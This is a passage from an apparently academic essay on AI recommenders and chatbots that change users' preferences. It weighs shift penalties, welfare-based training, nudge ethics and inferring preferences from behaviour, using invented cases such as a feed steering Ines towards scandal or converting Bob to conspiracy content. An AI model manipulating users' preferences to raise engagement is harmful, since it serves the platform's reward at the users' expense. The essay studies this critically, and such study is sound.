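Real preferences are also harder to measure than a symbol such as $\theta_0$ suggests. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the scenarios over several sessions within about two weeks. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answer to the same scenario between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average, and more often in harder cases. Some seemed to have simplified how they decided, while others seemed to vary at random.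 A system should follow a change that comes from further thought but not one that comes from tiredness, and the choices alone did not reliably distinguish the two. Designers who treat one day's answers as a person's initial preferences may therefore keep judging outcomes by a passing mood.

### Desires from other times

Philosophers have studied the same problem for people who make choices about their own lives. In *Prudence*, Bricker (1980) analyses a prudent life as one in which the person always acts to best coordinate and satisfy their past, present and future desires. Bricker admits that only someone with extraordinary knowledge of their actual and possible lives could use this standard to make choices, so designers could use it as an ideal but not as a training signal.

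Parfit's example of a man who for years wanted to write poetry, but no longer does, casts doubt on whether past desires should count at all. Few people think the old desire gives him much reason to write now. Parfit discusses the *present-aim theory*, according to which people should act on what they want at the time. An assistant built on this theory would check what its user wants at each step and plan accordingly, so it would order Alice's fast food.

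Carroll and colleagues' appendix includes this kind of replanning, and it serves Derek badly. The assistant encourages him while he is ambitious, leaves him alone once he dislikes being a poet, and encourages him again when the ambition returns, so he spends his life starting and abandoning poetry. Alice also couldn't use such an assistant to bind herself, because it would release her whenever she asked.

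Parfit also distinguishes desires that are *conditional on their own persistence*. Bykvist explains that someone may want to be married only if they would still want it once married. Other desires express ideals, such as the wish to remain honest even if one stops caring about honesty. Designers could ask users which kind of desire they have. If Alice wanted healthy food only for as long as she cared about her health, her instruction would lapse when she stopped caring. However, her instruction covered *any* future request, and Derek accepted unhappiness in advance, so asking would not easily settle either case.

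### Letting each self judge its own life

Bykvist considers people who would prefer to be single if they married and would prefer to be married if they stayed single. He represents such cases with a grid of ratings, where a positive number means the person favours a life and a negative number means they dislike it.

| Who is judging | Rating of married life | Rating of single life |
|---|---|---|
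| The person, if they marry | −2 | 0 |
| The person, if they stay single | 8 | 6 |

Whichever life this person leads, they prefer the other one. Bykvist proposes comparing only the ratings on the diagonal, where each possible self rates the life it leads. The single person rates single life at 6 and the married person rates married life at −2, so single life is better. Other people's envy of a life doesn't make it better, and Bykvist thinks the envy of a self who never leads it doesn't either.

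A developer who compares the later survey answers of people using two versions of a chatbot is applying Bykvist's rule, since each group judges only the life it got. The rule gives a sensible answer for Derek, who would rate his life at −10 as a poet and at 0 otherwise. But it would also favor turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because he would then rate his life higher. Bykvist excludes such cases by assuming that all the preferences in the grid are rational, autonomous and authentic. Designers can't assume this, because one thing they need to find out is whether the system has undermined a user's autonomy. Bykvist also assumes that each person's ratings stay the same throughout a given life, and acknowledges that the rule doesn't deal with conflicts over time.

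The rule can also favour a life that all of a person's possible selves rank lower. Suppose a person who leads the first of two lives would rate the first at 0 and the second at −2, while the same person leading the second would rate them at 8 and 6. Both selves prefer the first life, but the rule favours the second because it uses only each life's rating by the self who leads it, which is 0 for the first and 6 for the second. Carroll and colleagues construct a similar case, in which a user initially values being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, and after influence values them at 25 and 20. Both selves would rather be left alone, yet real-time reward favours influence at all but the shortest horizon.

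Bykvist accepts this kind of verdict, while Carroll and colleagues think a system should respect what all the selves agree on. Their questions differ somewhat, because Bykvist asks which life is better for the person. A life can be better without anyone else being entitled to steer the person into it, so Carroll and colleagues' position is more persuasive for an AI system that acts on a user.

In *Comments on Krister Bykvist 'Prudence for Changing Selves'*, McKerlie (2007) agrees that prudence favours creating the self with the higher welfare, but suggests that regret should count separately. For example, someone may be satisfied with their career and still deeply regret never having written a book that expressed their best ideas. Bykvist answers that a rating of one's life as a whole already includes the regret. On this view, a company that subtracted a regret score from an overall life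 rating would count the regret twice.

### Changes that nobody can judge in advance

L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, teach people things they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they value. People don't know beforehand what they would be accepting or refusing, and afterwards they judge with values that the experience gave them. Paul concludes that they can't choose rationally in the usual way, by comparing how much they would value each outcome, but that they can still choose for the sake of discovering who they would become.

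Few news feeds change anyone this much, but a companion chatbot might if it became someone's closest confidant. A designer who agreed with Paul would treat neither the first-day survey nor the later one as decisive, but could warn people that the product may change what they want and let them decide whether to find out how.

The main objection is that people can learn from others. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, defends a theory in which people treat uncertainty about their future values like any other uncertainty. Someone considering parenthood can observe how it changed their friends, and a platform can observe millions of earlier users. Paul replies that a person who bases such a choice on statistics about others is not choosing authentically. This reply seems stronger against a company that uses the statistics to choose for its users than against users who consult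 the statistics themselves.

### Weighing the selves

Pettigrew's own problem was whether to adopt a child. He expected that he might come to value time with a child above time with friends, and did not know whether to decide by his present values or by those he would have as a parent. As Pettigrew later explained in a blog post, his answer is to treat himself as a collective of selves with different values. The collective evaluates an option $o$ by a weighted average,

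$$U(o)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,u_i(o),\qquad \sum_i\alpha_i=1,$$

where $u_i$ is the utility function of self $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its weight.

A designer could use this formula as a training objective, but which policy scores best depends heavily on the weights. Suppose Ines has become fond of scandal, and her feed can either show her more of it or gradually lead her back to politics. In the invented scores below, the last row gives her future rating of whichever policy the feed has followed.

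| Ines | More scandal | Back to politics | Equal weights | Weights favouring the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the first day | 2 | 8 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Now | 9 | 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| In a year | 9 | 7 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

With equal weights, scandal scores 6.7 and politics 6.0. With half the weight on the first-day Ines, scandal scores 5.5 and politics 6.5, so the feed should lead her back to politics. If the future self keeps a weight of one third, raising the past self's weight from one third to just above about 0.39 is enough to reverse the choice.

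Pettigrew spends the second half of the book on how to set the weights, including whether past selves deserve any and whether selves closer to the present deserve more. Carroll and colleagues consider the theory a significant step forward but doubt that designers would know how to choose weights for a long series of decisions. If designers reassessed the weights at every step, even reasonable weights could produce inconsistent plans. The average also assumes that designers can compare the ratings of different selves, so Ines's 9 for scandal today and her 8 for politics on the first day must be on the same scale. Bykvist's rule and real-time reward both require a similar assumption.

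Pettigrew's theory is about people who choose for themselves, but an AI system can shape the preferences of the person it chooses for. The feed helped to produce the future Ines who rates scandal at 9. Giving her future preferences any weight rewards the feed for making her easy to please, while giving them none means her past and present preferences alone decide the outcome, however she changes. No set of weights avoids both problems in general unless designers can discount preferences that came about illegitimately.

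One test of a *nudge*, which steers people's choices without removing any options, is whether people judge themselves better off for it. Paul and Sunstein (2019) objected that people may approve of a nudge only because it changed their values. According to Carroll and colleagues, Pettigrew's alternative requires people to approve of the nudge both before and after it, once they have decided how much weight to give their different selves. This test is a forerunner of Carroll and colleagues' *unambiguous desirability*, which requires every reward function to rate a policy at least as highly as inaction. A nudge towards conspiracy content would fail Pettigrew's test if the unconverted Bob gave little weight to the self he would become, but a nudge that got Diana off the sofa might fail it too.

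Designers could also take the weights from users' *meta-preferences*, their preferences about which preferences to have. In Pettigrew's book, Giang values seriousness and sees no point in frivolity, but he would like to value frivolity a little more and could learn to by spending time with a friend. Voorhoeve argues in a paper on welfare that people care a great deal about having the preferences they want to have. A chatbot that made Giang slightly more frivolous would change him in a way he already endorsed, whereas Bob, before his conversion, dreads what he would become. Carroll and colleagues can express such wishes only indirectly in their mathematics, and they suggest extending it so that a reward function can evaluate a change from one reward function to another. Designers would also have to record users' meta-preferences before the system had much influence, because a chatbot that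 can change people's preferences may also change their meta-preferences.

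## Status-quo bias and paternalism

Recording users' preferences before a system can influence them is little use if something else has already distorted them. Suppose Ines spent a year on another news app before she joined her feed, and that app raised her chance of opening a sensational story from 32 to 52 per cent. A penalty based on her initial preferences would use 52 per cent as the baseline, so a feed that led her back to 32 would lose reward for the full 20-point change. Carroll and colleagues can estimate a user's initial preferences from later choices, but only as they were when the platform's own records began.

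### Preferences that fit bad circumstances

In La Fontaine's fable, a starving fox sees ripe grapes that it cannot reach and decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016) uses the term *adaptive preferences* for wants that have adjusted in this way to what seems possible. Elster criticizes the utilitarian idea that a just choice is one that satisfies people's wants. By that measure, nobody loses anything if the fox never gets the grapes, since it thinks them sour. Elster objects that the fox thinks this only because it cannot have them.

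A shift penalty can make the same mistake. Suppose a young woman from a town where almost nobody goes to university tells a careers chatbot that she doesn't want to go either. If designers take her answer as the baseline, the chatbot loses reward if it changes her mind. *Constructive Alignment* cites feminist and critical race scholars who refuse to take such preferences at face value, because unequal power shapes what people want from work, care and risk. It also notes that public health campaigns try to change wants that come from addiction or misinformation. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) goes further and argues that even coherent human preferences often drive societies towards dysfunction, so developers should not align AI to people's aggregated preferences at all.

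Defenders of the baseline can reply that adaptation is often sensible. If a violinist injures a hand and comes to prefer teaching, few people would want a chatbot to revive the old ambition. Breakey notes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few commentators dismiss adaptive preferences entirely. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences that philosophers had called irrational are fully rational, and proposes using the person's own appraisal to tell good ones from bad.

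Designers who can overrule a preference because it is adaptive also gain a way to ignore complaints. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) raises the worry that developers could abuse the power to "correct" feedback towards people's supposed true values by removing feedback they find inconvenient. A company could claim, for instance, that users who hate its new feed have merely adapted to the old one.

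The objection also applies to long-term training. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes adaptive preferences as a common reason for rejecting happiness as the measure of well-being. Elster considers the extreme case, in which people's preferences adapt without limit and whatever anyone does will satisfy them. In that case, a system trained on later satisfaction would get as much reward for lowering Tom's expectations of friendship as for finding him friends. This objection seems to count more against the survey than against the penalty, because a baseline preserves existing adaptations, while a reward for satisfaction can encourage new ones.

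### The catalogue behind a random feed

The natural baseline allows for the changes a user would undergo with a random recommender, but those changes depend on the catalogue it picks from, and somebody decides what goes into that catalogue. The earlier estimate that Ines's natural trajectory would reach 42 per cent after a hundred stories assumed that half the available stories were sensational. It would reach 48 per cent if four fifths were sensational, and 36 per cent if one fifth were. A company could therefore make more of its feed's drift count as safe by buying more sensational stories.

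Any arrangement of options has some influence on what people choose. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) describes Gretchen, who happily eats high-calorie lunches until her employer puts salad and fruit where people see them first. She then chooses salad and likes it just as much. Neither choice is an error, and the employer has to put something first.

Defenders can reply that random influence, even when large, isn't stronger where the company would profit from it. Designers could address the problem with the catalogue by simulating the baseline on stories from many publishers instead of the company's own. They would still have to choose the publishers, but outsiders could inspect that choice more easily than a trained policy.

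### Teaching, therapy and moral growth

Some of the best evidence that AI can change people for the better concerns conspiracy theories. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites experiments by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI reduced deeply held conspiracy beliefs by 20 per cent for at least two months. If shifts were measured from an initial baseline recorded after Bob's conversion, a chatbot would be penalized for helping him in this way.

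Tomašev and colleagues model what happens when assistants hold a whole population to old values. Each person has values $V$, and each assistant has a record $M$ of them. Circumstances favour certain values $E$, which change over time. Leaving out chance and the influence of other people, the rules for each step are

$$V_{t+1}=V_t+w(E_t-V_t)+\alpha(M_t-V_t),\qquad M_{t+1}=M_t+\eta(V_t-M_t).$$

People learn from experience at rate $w$, the assistant pulls them towards its record with strength $\alpha$, and it updates the record at rate $\eta$. If circumstances change by a steady amount $v$ per step, these rules imply that people's values eventually trail behind by

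$$\frac{v}{w}\Big(1+\frac{\alpha}{\eta}\Big).$$

Without the assistant, the lag would be $v/w$. With the assistant, it is five times as large when $\alpha=0.2$ and $\eta=0.05$. If the assistant never updates its record, as with a permanent initial baseline, people don't catch up even after circumstances stop changing. With $w=0.1$ and the same $\alpha$, they settle a third of the way from the old values to the new ones.

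The model assumes that each set of circumstances has a best set of values and that experience leads people towards it, so it can't show that moral change is usually progress. The researchers point out that resisting a change in society can be a moral duty. But the model does show that a slowly updated record can hold people back even if nobody intends it to.

Designers can partly answer the objection by exempting changes that users ask for. People usually ask for teaching and therapy, so an AI tutor could avoid a penalty when its pupil becomes more interested in mathematics. Moral growth is harder to exempt, because people seldom ask to be shown that their moral views are wrong.

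### The reversal test

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines *status quo bias* as an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. The paper cites a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Researchers offered everyone the same six combinations of reliability and price. Of the customers with reliable service, 60.2 per cent chose to keep it and 5.7 per cent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with less reliable service, 58.3 per cent chose to keep it and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable service. Users of two different feeds might likewise ask designers to protect the tastes their own feed had given them.

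Bostrom and Ord devised their test to assess arguments against raising human intelligence. People who think it would be bad to change some quantity in one direction should also consider changing it in the other. If they think both changes would be bad, they should explain why the present value is a local optimum, a point from which a small move either way makes things worse. Few points on a long scale are local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one. People who can't explain why it is one have reason to suspect that they suffer from status quo bias.

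Suppose Ines starts using a feed with a 20 per cent chance of opening a long investigative report, and the feed loses one point of reward for each percentage point that her chance moves away from 20. A new version of the feed would raise her chance to 30 per cent and lose ten points. To apply the test, we consider a version that would lower her chance to 10 per cent. It would also lose ten points, so the designers have treated 20 per cent as better than either alternative and need to explain why.

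Bostrom and Ord examine four possible explanations. One is evolutionary adaptation, which may well have made the human heart the best size for the body. Ines may have spent years fitting her reading to her life, but earlier apps and chance also shaped it. Another is transition costs, but Ines would go through the transition once and could enjoy the new interest for decades. A third is that a radical change may replace a person with somebody else, but a ten-point shift in interest in journalism is unlikely to do that.

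The remaining explanation, risk, justifies the penalty much better. Bostrom and Ord accept that risk favours the status quo only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains, and they stress that unforeseen consequences can also be good. But a feed trained on engagement favours changes that raise engagement, whether or not they are good for the user. Suppose half of all possible ten-point changes would do Ines one unit of good and the other half one unit of harm. A change picked at random would then do her no harm on average. But if harmful changes tend to raise engagement more, training might favour a set of changes of which three quarters are harmful, and the average change would do her half a unit of harm. The designers can then defend the penalty without believing that 20 per cent is ideal, because they need only distrust the process that would change it. This defence doesn't extend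 to a tutor whose reward depends on what Ines learns.

Bostrom and Ord also describe a *double reversal test*, in which a poison enters the water supply and slightly lowers everyone's intelligence, and people take a permanent gene therapy to compensate. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so intelligence will rise above its original level. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. The result is the same as if people had taken the therapy without any poisoning, so those who welcome it here should not object to the higher level itself.

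Ines's feed can face the same situation. Suppose a rival app starts to reduce her interest in investigative reports by ten points, and her feed adds background notes that permanently raise it by ten, so her interest stays at 20 per cent. Then the rival app closes and her interest begins to climb to 30. The penalty would reward the feed for pushing it back down, though few people would want that. A stepwise baseline would give the feed no such reward.

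### A price on change, and the right to change people

Carroll and colleagues describe a departure from their safe shifts as a reason to investigate further, and they don't conclude that the change is bad. Even with the penalty in training, a system can still change its users if the gain outweighs the penalty.

But the system accepts the penalty whenever a change brings in enough engagement to outweigh it. Suppose the system gains one point for each click and loses one for each unit of change in Ines's taste. If shifting her taste ten units towards investigative reports brings six extra clicks, and shifting it ten units towards scandal brings fifteen, the feed makes only the second shift. The penalty therefore lets through the changes that increase engagement most, which may not be the most beneficial ones. Human reviewers could correct this, but only if they examine the changes the penalty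 prevented as well as those it allowed.

Defenders can also argue that a private company has no mandate to improve its users. *Constructive Alignment* describes schools and public health bodies that deliberately shape what people want, but these usually have legal duties and answer to the public in ways that a company running a news feed doesn't. This is a good argument against a company deciding on its own which tastes Ines ought to have, but a weaker one for holding her tastes still, because the company has no mandate for that either. If Ines asks for help changing her tastes, her request gives the company a mandate to help.

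### Paternalism in both remedies

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) gives the example of one author who dislikes mushrooms but wishes to like them. A recipe app penalized for shifting users away from their initial preferences would lose reward for helping this person acquire the taste. The penalty requires no judgment about which tastes are best, but it still obstructs a choice the person has made about their own life.

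Long-term training can override what a user wants in the moment. A user who asks a chatbot for reassurance late at night may get a gentle challenge instead, because similar users who were challenged reported less regret months later. Sunstein distinguishes paternalism about means from paternalism about ends. A satellite navigation device is paternalistic about means, since it is designed to find a better route than the driver would, but the driver chooses the destination. Long-term training is paternalistic only about means if the user chose the goal, and about ends if the developer set the goal with its own index of well-being. Letting users overrule the system reduces the paternalism in either case, though users may not notice when it is steering them.

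### Better off, as judged by themselves

Thaler and Sunstein, who developed the theory of nudges, accept mild paternalism but use people's own judgment of whether they are better off to limit it. Sunstein divides the cases into three kinds.

| Kind of case | Sunstein's example | The person's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| A clear earlier preference | Luke wants to take his heart medicine but forgets, and his doctor texts him | Approves before and after |
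| A self-control problem | Ted wants to stop smoking, and graphic warnings help him quit | Approves before and after |
| A preference the nudge creates | Mary's default is either a cheap or a generous health plan, and she prefers whichever she gets | Approves of either result |

An assistant that helps Alice keep to her diet resembles the warnings that help Ted. Tom's chatbot is more like Mary's default, because he would be content afterwards whether it led him to the choir or to solitude. For such cases, Sunstein suggests studying people's welfare directly or finding out what informed people do when they have to choose actively. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about life-changing experiences, where people might be happy with either choice.

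Sunstein argues that the standard still rules out some nudges, since Gretchen's cafeteria would fail it if she disliked the salad. This protects people from an employer who rearranges a counter once, but less so from a system that training has selected for its ability to make people approve of the result.

It is also unclear whose judgment counts before the nudge. Thaler and Sunstein look for the preferences people would have without their errors and biases. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects that behavioural economists have found no stable preference ranking beneath those errors and biases. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, gives the example of someone who pays £140 a month into a pension and could pay £200. Whether they would approve of a nudge towards £200 depends on whether their indifference to their future self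 is an error or part of what they value.

Pettigrew also shows that asking people both before and after a nudge isn't enough. In his example, someone considering adoption values parenthood at 128 and a child-free life at 120. After adopting, they would value life in general much less but still prefer parenthood, by 12 to 8. They would approve of a nudge towards adoption at both times, but it would leave them far worse off. Under his weighted average of selves, with three quarters of the weight on the present one, adoption scores 99 and staying child-free 120, so the nudge fails.

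The same weights permit a nudge that the person at first opposes. For example, someone might rate parenthood at 8 and a child-free life at 12, but rate parenthood at 128 once they had a child. Adoption then scores 38, against 12 for remaining child-free, and any later rating above 24 would be enough to pass this part of the test. A loving parent's rating may deserve that influence, but an AI system might produce equally strong ratings by other means. Bob values conspiracy content at −100 now and would value it at 100 after conversion, so converting him scores −50, against 10 for leaving him alone. If the recommender made him fanatical enough to value it at more than 340, converting him would pass the test both before and after the change.

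### Preferences about preferences

Ashton and Franklin argue that no analysis of causes can separate welcome preference changes from unwelcome ones, so designers have to learn users' meta-preferences. They distinguish several kinds. People can like or dislike a preference they already have, as when someone enjoys a film but wishes they didn't. They can also want to have different preferences in future, as when someone wants to enjoy mushrooms. Someone may dislike a preference without wanting to lose it, as with a guilty pleasure. People also have preferences about how their preferences change, and many welcome a change that comes from their own study but resent the same change if somebody else engineered it.

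A recommender could use this information by predicting how an item would change a user and asking permission before showing it, much as film ratings warn people about violence. It could also show users what it has inferred about them. Someone who watched three 1970s musicals with a visiting aunt could then say that the musicals don't reflect a new taste.

Asking Ines's permission for each story wouldn't have helped her, because no single story changed her enough to seem worth refusing. Instead, the feed would have had to tell her that a month of similar stories would probably take her from 32 to 52 per cent.

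Ashton and Franklin think that meta-preferences are more stable than preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what people want for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. But they concede that a recommender might change users' meta-preferences first and then change their preferences with permission, though they don't know how easy this would be. Adding another level, at which people judge their meta-preferences, only gives the system something else to change. Recording meta-preferences early avoids this, but the record has the same weaknesses as any other baseline.

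### Judging how a change came about

The penalty measures how far someone's preferences have moved, while other accounts assess the process that moved them. Ammann's *The Value Change Problem*, a sequence of posts on the Alignment Forum, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Legitimacy here depends on whether people direct the change themselves and can slow, stop or reverse it while it is happening. Elster's complaint about the fox also concerns process, since the fox's desires change through a mechanism it isn't aware of.

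Suppose two readers each go from opening 20 per cent of investigative reports to 50 per cent. One asked the feed for a reading course, knew what it was for and could have stopped at any time. The other had no such plan, but the feed kept her reading by using her fear of missing out. A distance measure gives both changes the same penalty, while under a process account only the first is acceptable. Ines's case falls between the two. The feed neither deceived nor forced her, and she could have left, but she never chose the change and didn't know it was happening.

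This approach allows teaching and therapy without a list of good outcomes, and it lets people recover from bad starting points if they take part in the recovery. But it can forbid too much, such as a residential addiction treatment that someone may reasonably choose because it is hard to leave halfway through. It can also permit changes that turn out badly, since an assistant could persuade Derek to become a poet by entirely honest means. Training a system on process also requires measuring that process, and a system rewarded whenever users confirm that they want to continue would learn to obtain confirmations. The approach therefore seems better suited to rules about what a system may do, such as a ban on hidden steering, than to a score for training to maximize.

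### What people say they want

People often approve of influence that serves goals they already have. Sunstein cites surveys in which strong majorities in the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Italy and Australia endorsed nudges towards healthy lifestyles. In his own preliminary survey of about 200 people recruited online, 70 per cent thought they had some problem with self-control. These people might welcome a chatbot's help, but the surveys asked about health policy and habits, and people can approve of a nudge for the public without wanting one for themselves.

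Evidence about AI points the other way. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed answers from 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries. Respondents were asked to imagine instructing an AI language model and to describe, in two to five sentences, the traits it should always show and any behaviour they did not want. The researchers sorted the answers by theme and counted 265 people who opposed the AI being "influential", 12 who wanted it to be and 5 with mixed views. The opponents made up 18 per cent of respondents, more than opposed any other trait.

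The other 82 per cent may also object to an AI that influenced them. The survey had no question about influence, and about 81 per cent of respondents didn't mention it. The 18 per cent also includes people who complained only that AI is biased, because the researchers put bias and attempts to influence users under one heading. Two people who independently coded a tenth of the answers agreed only moderately across the themes as a whole. The figure is still notable, since respondents raised the matter unprompted in answers that averaged 40 words, and many of them said they wanted to make their own decisions.

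Respondents often distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request. That distinction would reconcile the two sets of results if people welcome help towards a goal they chose but object to steering they didn't ask for. The surveys can't confirm this, because none of them included a question about whether people would let an AI change what they want.

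## Whether preferences and welfare can be inferred from behaviour

A shift penalty requires an estimate of the preferences a user would have had without the system, and long-term training requires an estimate of how well the user's life is going. Designers would have a reason to choose one remedy if they could make its estimate much better than the other, but platforms mostly record what people do, and behaviour alone is not enough to determine either quantity.

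### One behaviour, many explanations

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* $p$, which turns those wants into actions, with all the person's biases and mistakes. The person's behaviour is $\pi=p(R)$. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce $\pi$.

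Suppose Ines opens every scandal story and skips every dry report. Two explanations fit equally well:

- She wants scandal, and she chooses what she wants.
- She wants dry reports, and she always chooses the opposite of what she wants.

In general, if a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ together fit someone's behaviour, so do $-p$ and $-R$, where $-p$ responds to each reward function as $p$ would to its negative. More observation can't show which pair is right, since the result already assumes an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation. A system that acts on the reward function it has inferred can therefore go badly wrong. Whatever it does, there is some reward function under which its shortfall from the best possible outcome is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

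Armstrong and Mindermann show that this ambiguity can't be resolved by preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do. The reversed explanation is hardly more complex than the original, because it only adds two minus signs. Some of the simplest explanations are also absurd, such as that the person wants nothing and merely behaves this way. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a full proof, that a realistic explanation is more complex than the absurd ones because it has to specify the strength of every bias. For example, it has to specify why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

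Rival explanations of the same behaviour can also be sensible. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, a player with a strong hand calls a confident opponent's bet. She may want the money and judge from the odds that her hand is better, or she may want to charm her opponent by letting him win and judge from his manner that his hand is better. The call fits both goals, even though they are opposites here. We could learn more by watching her play when she knows his cards, but only if we assume that she usually acts sensibly on what she knows. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative assumption*, which observers have to make because they cannot learn it from observation. People share many such assumptions, which explains why they often agree that a friend is being irrational.

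Designers make normative assumptions too. The 2022 shift penalty relies on a user model in which people tend to pick items that suit their preferences, and platforms that train on retention assume that people return to what is good for them. Designers need something besides behaviour to justify these assumptions, although the theorem doesn't show that they are false.

### When more use means less value

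*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a more familiar kind of inconsistency. Each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the paper treats the reflective side's preferences as the real ones. The user views one item after another. While the reflective side is interested, each item is worth $v$ to it on average, and every item takes time that would be worth $W$ elsewhere. After each item, the reflective side stays interested with probability $q$. With probability $p$, called the content's "moreishness", the item appeals to the impulsive side, and the user goes on to the next one without deciding to.

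On average, the user views $1/(1-q)$ items with interest and then another $p/(1-p)$ without any. The expected value of a visit, $S$, and its expected length, $T$, are therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[S]=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p},\qquad \mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If the expected value is negative, the user stays away, and both are zero. With $v=3$, $W=1$ and $q=0.5$, the results are as follows.

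| Moreishness $p$ | Items per visit | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

As the platform makes its content more moreish, engagement triples and the value of a visit falls to zero, and then the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only moreishness, the level that maximizes engagement always leaves the user with zero value. This is true even if the company wants to help its users and uses engagement to measure how much they benefit.

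Longer visits can also be a good sign. If $p$ is 0 and $q$ rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the average visit grows from two items to four and its value rises from 4 to 8. If $q$ stays at 0.5 and $p$ rises to two thirds instead, the average visit also grows to four items, but its value falls to 2. A platform that measures only average visit length can't tell these cases apart. If more tempting items are also slightly more valuable, so that $v=3+p$, the best level of moreishness is about 0.29 rather than zero.

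Both remedies can go wrong in this way. If designers infer Ines's initial preferences from her clicks, they may mistake her temptations for her tastes, and the penalty then discourages the feed from weakening those temptations. A feed trained on retention loses reward when she quits, but as long as she keeps coming, it gets as much reward for a visit worth nothing to her as for a good one. The model also assumes that users have fixed tastes and can predict how much they will get out of a visit, so it doesn't cover a reader who gradually becomes fond of scandal.

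### Telling temptation from value

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, try to separate the two by comparing what people choose with how they rate it afterwards. Each item has a value $u$, which they call enrichment, and a temptation $\tau$, and both can differ between users. A user picks the option with the highest choice score and then rates it according to a feedback score:

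$$\text{choice}=\lambda_C u+(1-\lambda_C)\tau,\qquad \text{feedback}=\lambda_F u+(1-\lambda_F)\tau.$$

The key assumption is that value counts for more when people rate an item than when they choose it ($\lambda_F>\lambda_C$). Typical weights in the paper's simulations are 0.25 for choosing and 0.75 for rating. With these weights, a story with a choice score of 8 and a feedback score of 4 has a value of 2 and a temptation of 10. But if the weight for rating is 0.5, the same scores imply a value of −4, so the reader would have been better off without the story. The method has to estimate these weights from the same data as everything else.

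We also can't tell from the data which of the two components is the value. If we swap $u$ and $\tau$ and replace each weight with one minus itself, every choice and every rating stays the same, but the value is now 10 and the temptation is 2. To rule this out, we have to assume that ratings reflect value more than choices do. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. It is plausible for films, since rating a film usually takes more thought than picking one, but less plausible for chatbots, because people give higher ratings to replies that flatter them.

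The method needs further assumptions about *outside options*, the things a user could do instead of using the platform, because a good recommendation depends on the alternative. Recommending only the most valuable items is not enough, because users may not watch them. One of the researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix's DVD service and returned it unwatched four months later. Someone who would otherwise gamble online may need a fairly tempting video, while a student who should be revising is better off with a dull one. Anwar and colleagues assume that the appeal of outside options follows a normal distribution and is unrelated to their value, and that users can report their average value in a short survey.

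In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, their recommender gave users more value than recommenders based on clicks, ratings or value alone. They also tested it on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, but the data don't record which films people were offered and chose, so they simulated this. They fitted their model on the assumption that the ratings reflected only value, then treated the fitted model as the truth when they compared recommenders. The tests show how much the method could help if its assumptions hold, but they don't check those assumptions against real people's welfare.

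### What it costs users to steer

Users could also try to teach an algorithm what they value by refusing content that tempts them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) calculates how much this would burden them. In the model, a user's reflective side decides whether to open an item, but the impulsive side decides how long to stay. The algorithm maximizes time spent and infers each user's type from their refusals.

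Suppose a scandal story is worth 4 to a reader and an investigation is worth 5, but she spends twice as long on the scandal. Most other readers like scandal, so the algorithm shows it by default. If she refuses a scandal story, she loses 4 points now and gains one point on each later item. This is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. With $r_a$ for the value of the tempting item, $r_b$ for the better one and $\gamma$ for the user's discount factor, the condition is

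$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}>\frac{r_b}{r_b-r_a}.$$

The left side is the user's effective horizon, which here must be longer than five items. If the scandal story were worth 4.9, the horizon would have to be longer than fifty. Users who look far enough ahead lose only a fixed amount, however long the session lasts, while the others give in to the tempting content and their loss grows with every item.

A deliberately inconvenient button for showing disinterest would make it easier for the reader to steer the algorithm. If pressing it lowers her payoff by half a point, the required horizon in the first example falls from 5 items to 3.5. The button helps because she can reveal her preference while still opening some of the tempting stories. The algorithm would learn less from a button that was effortless to press, since anyone might press it.

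Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm has a correct model of how each type of user behaves. The first assumption fails for Ines after twenty sessions, because by then she no longer wants to steer the feed away from scandal. Steering also makes behaviour harder to interpret, because a reader who skips a story she would have enjoyed, to change what the feed recommends, looks the same in the logs as someone who dislikes such stories.

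### Which mistakes do more damage

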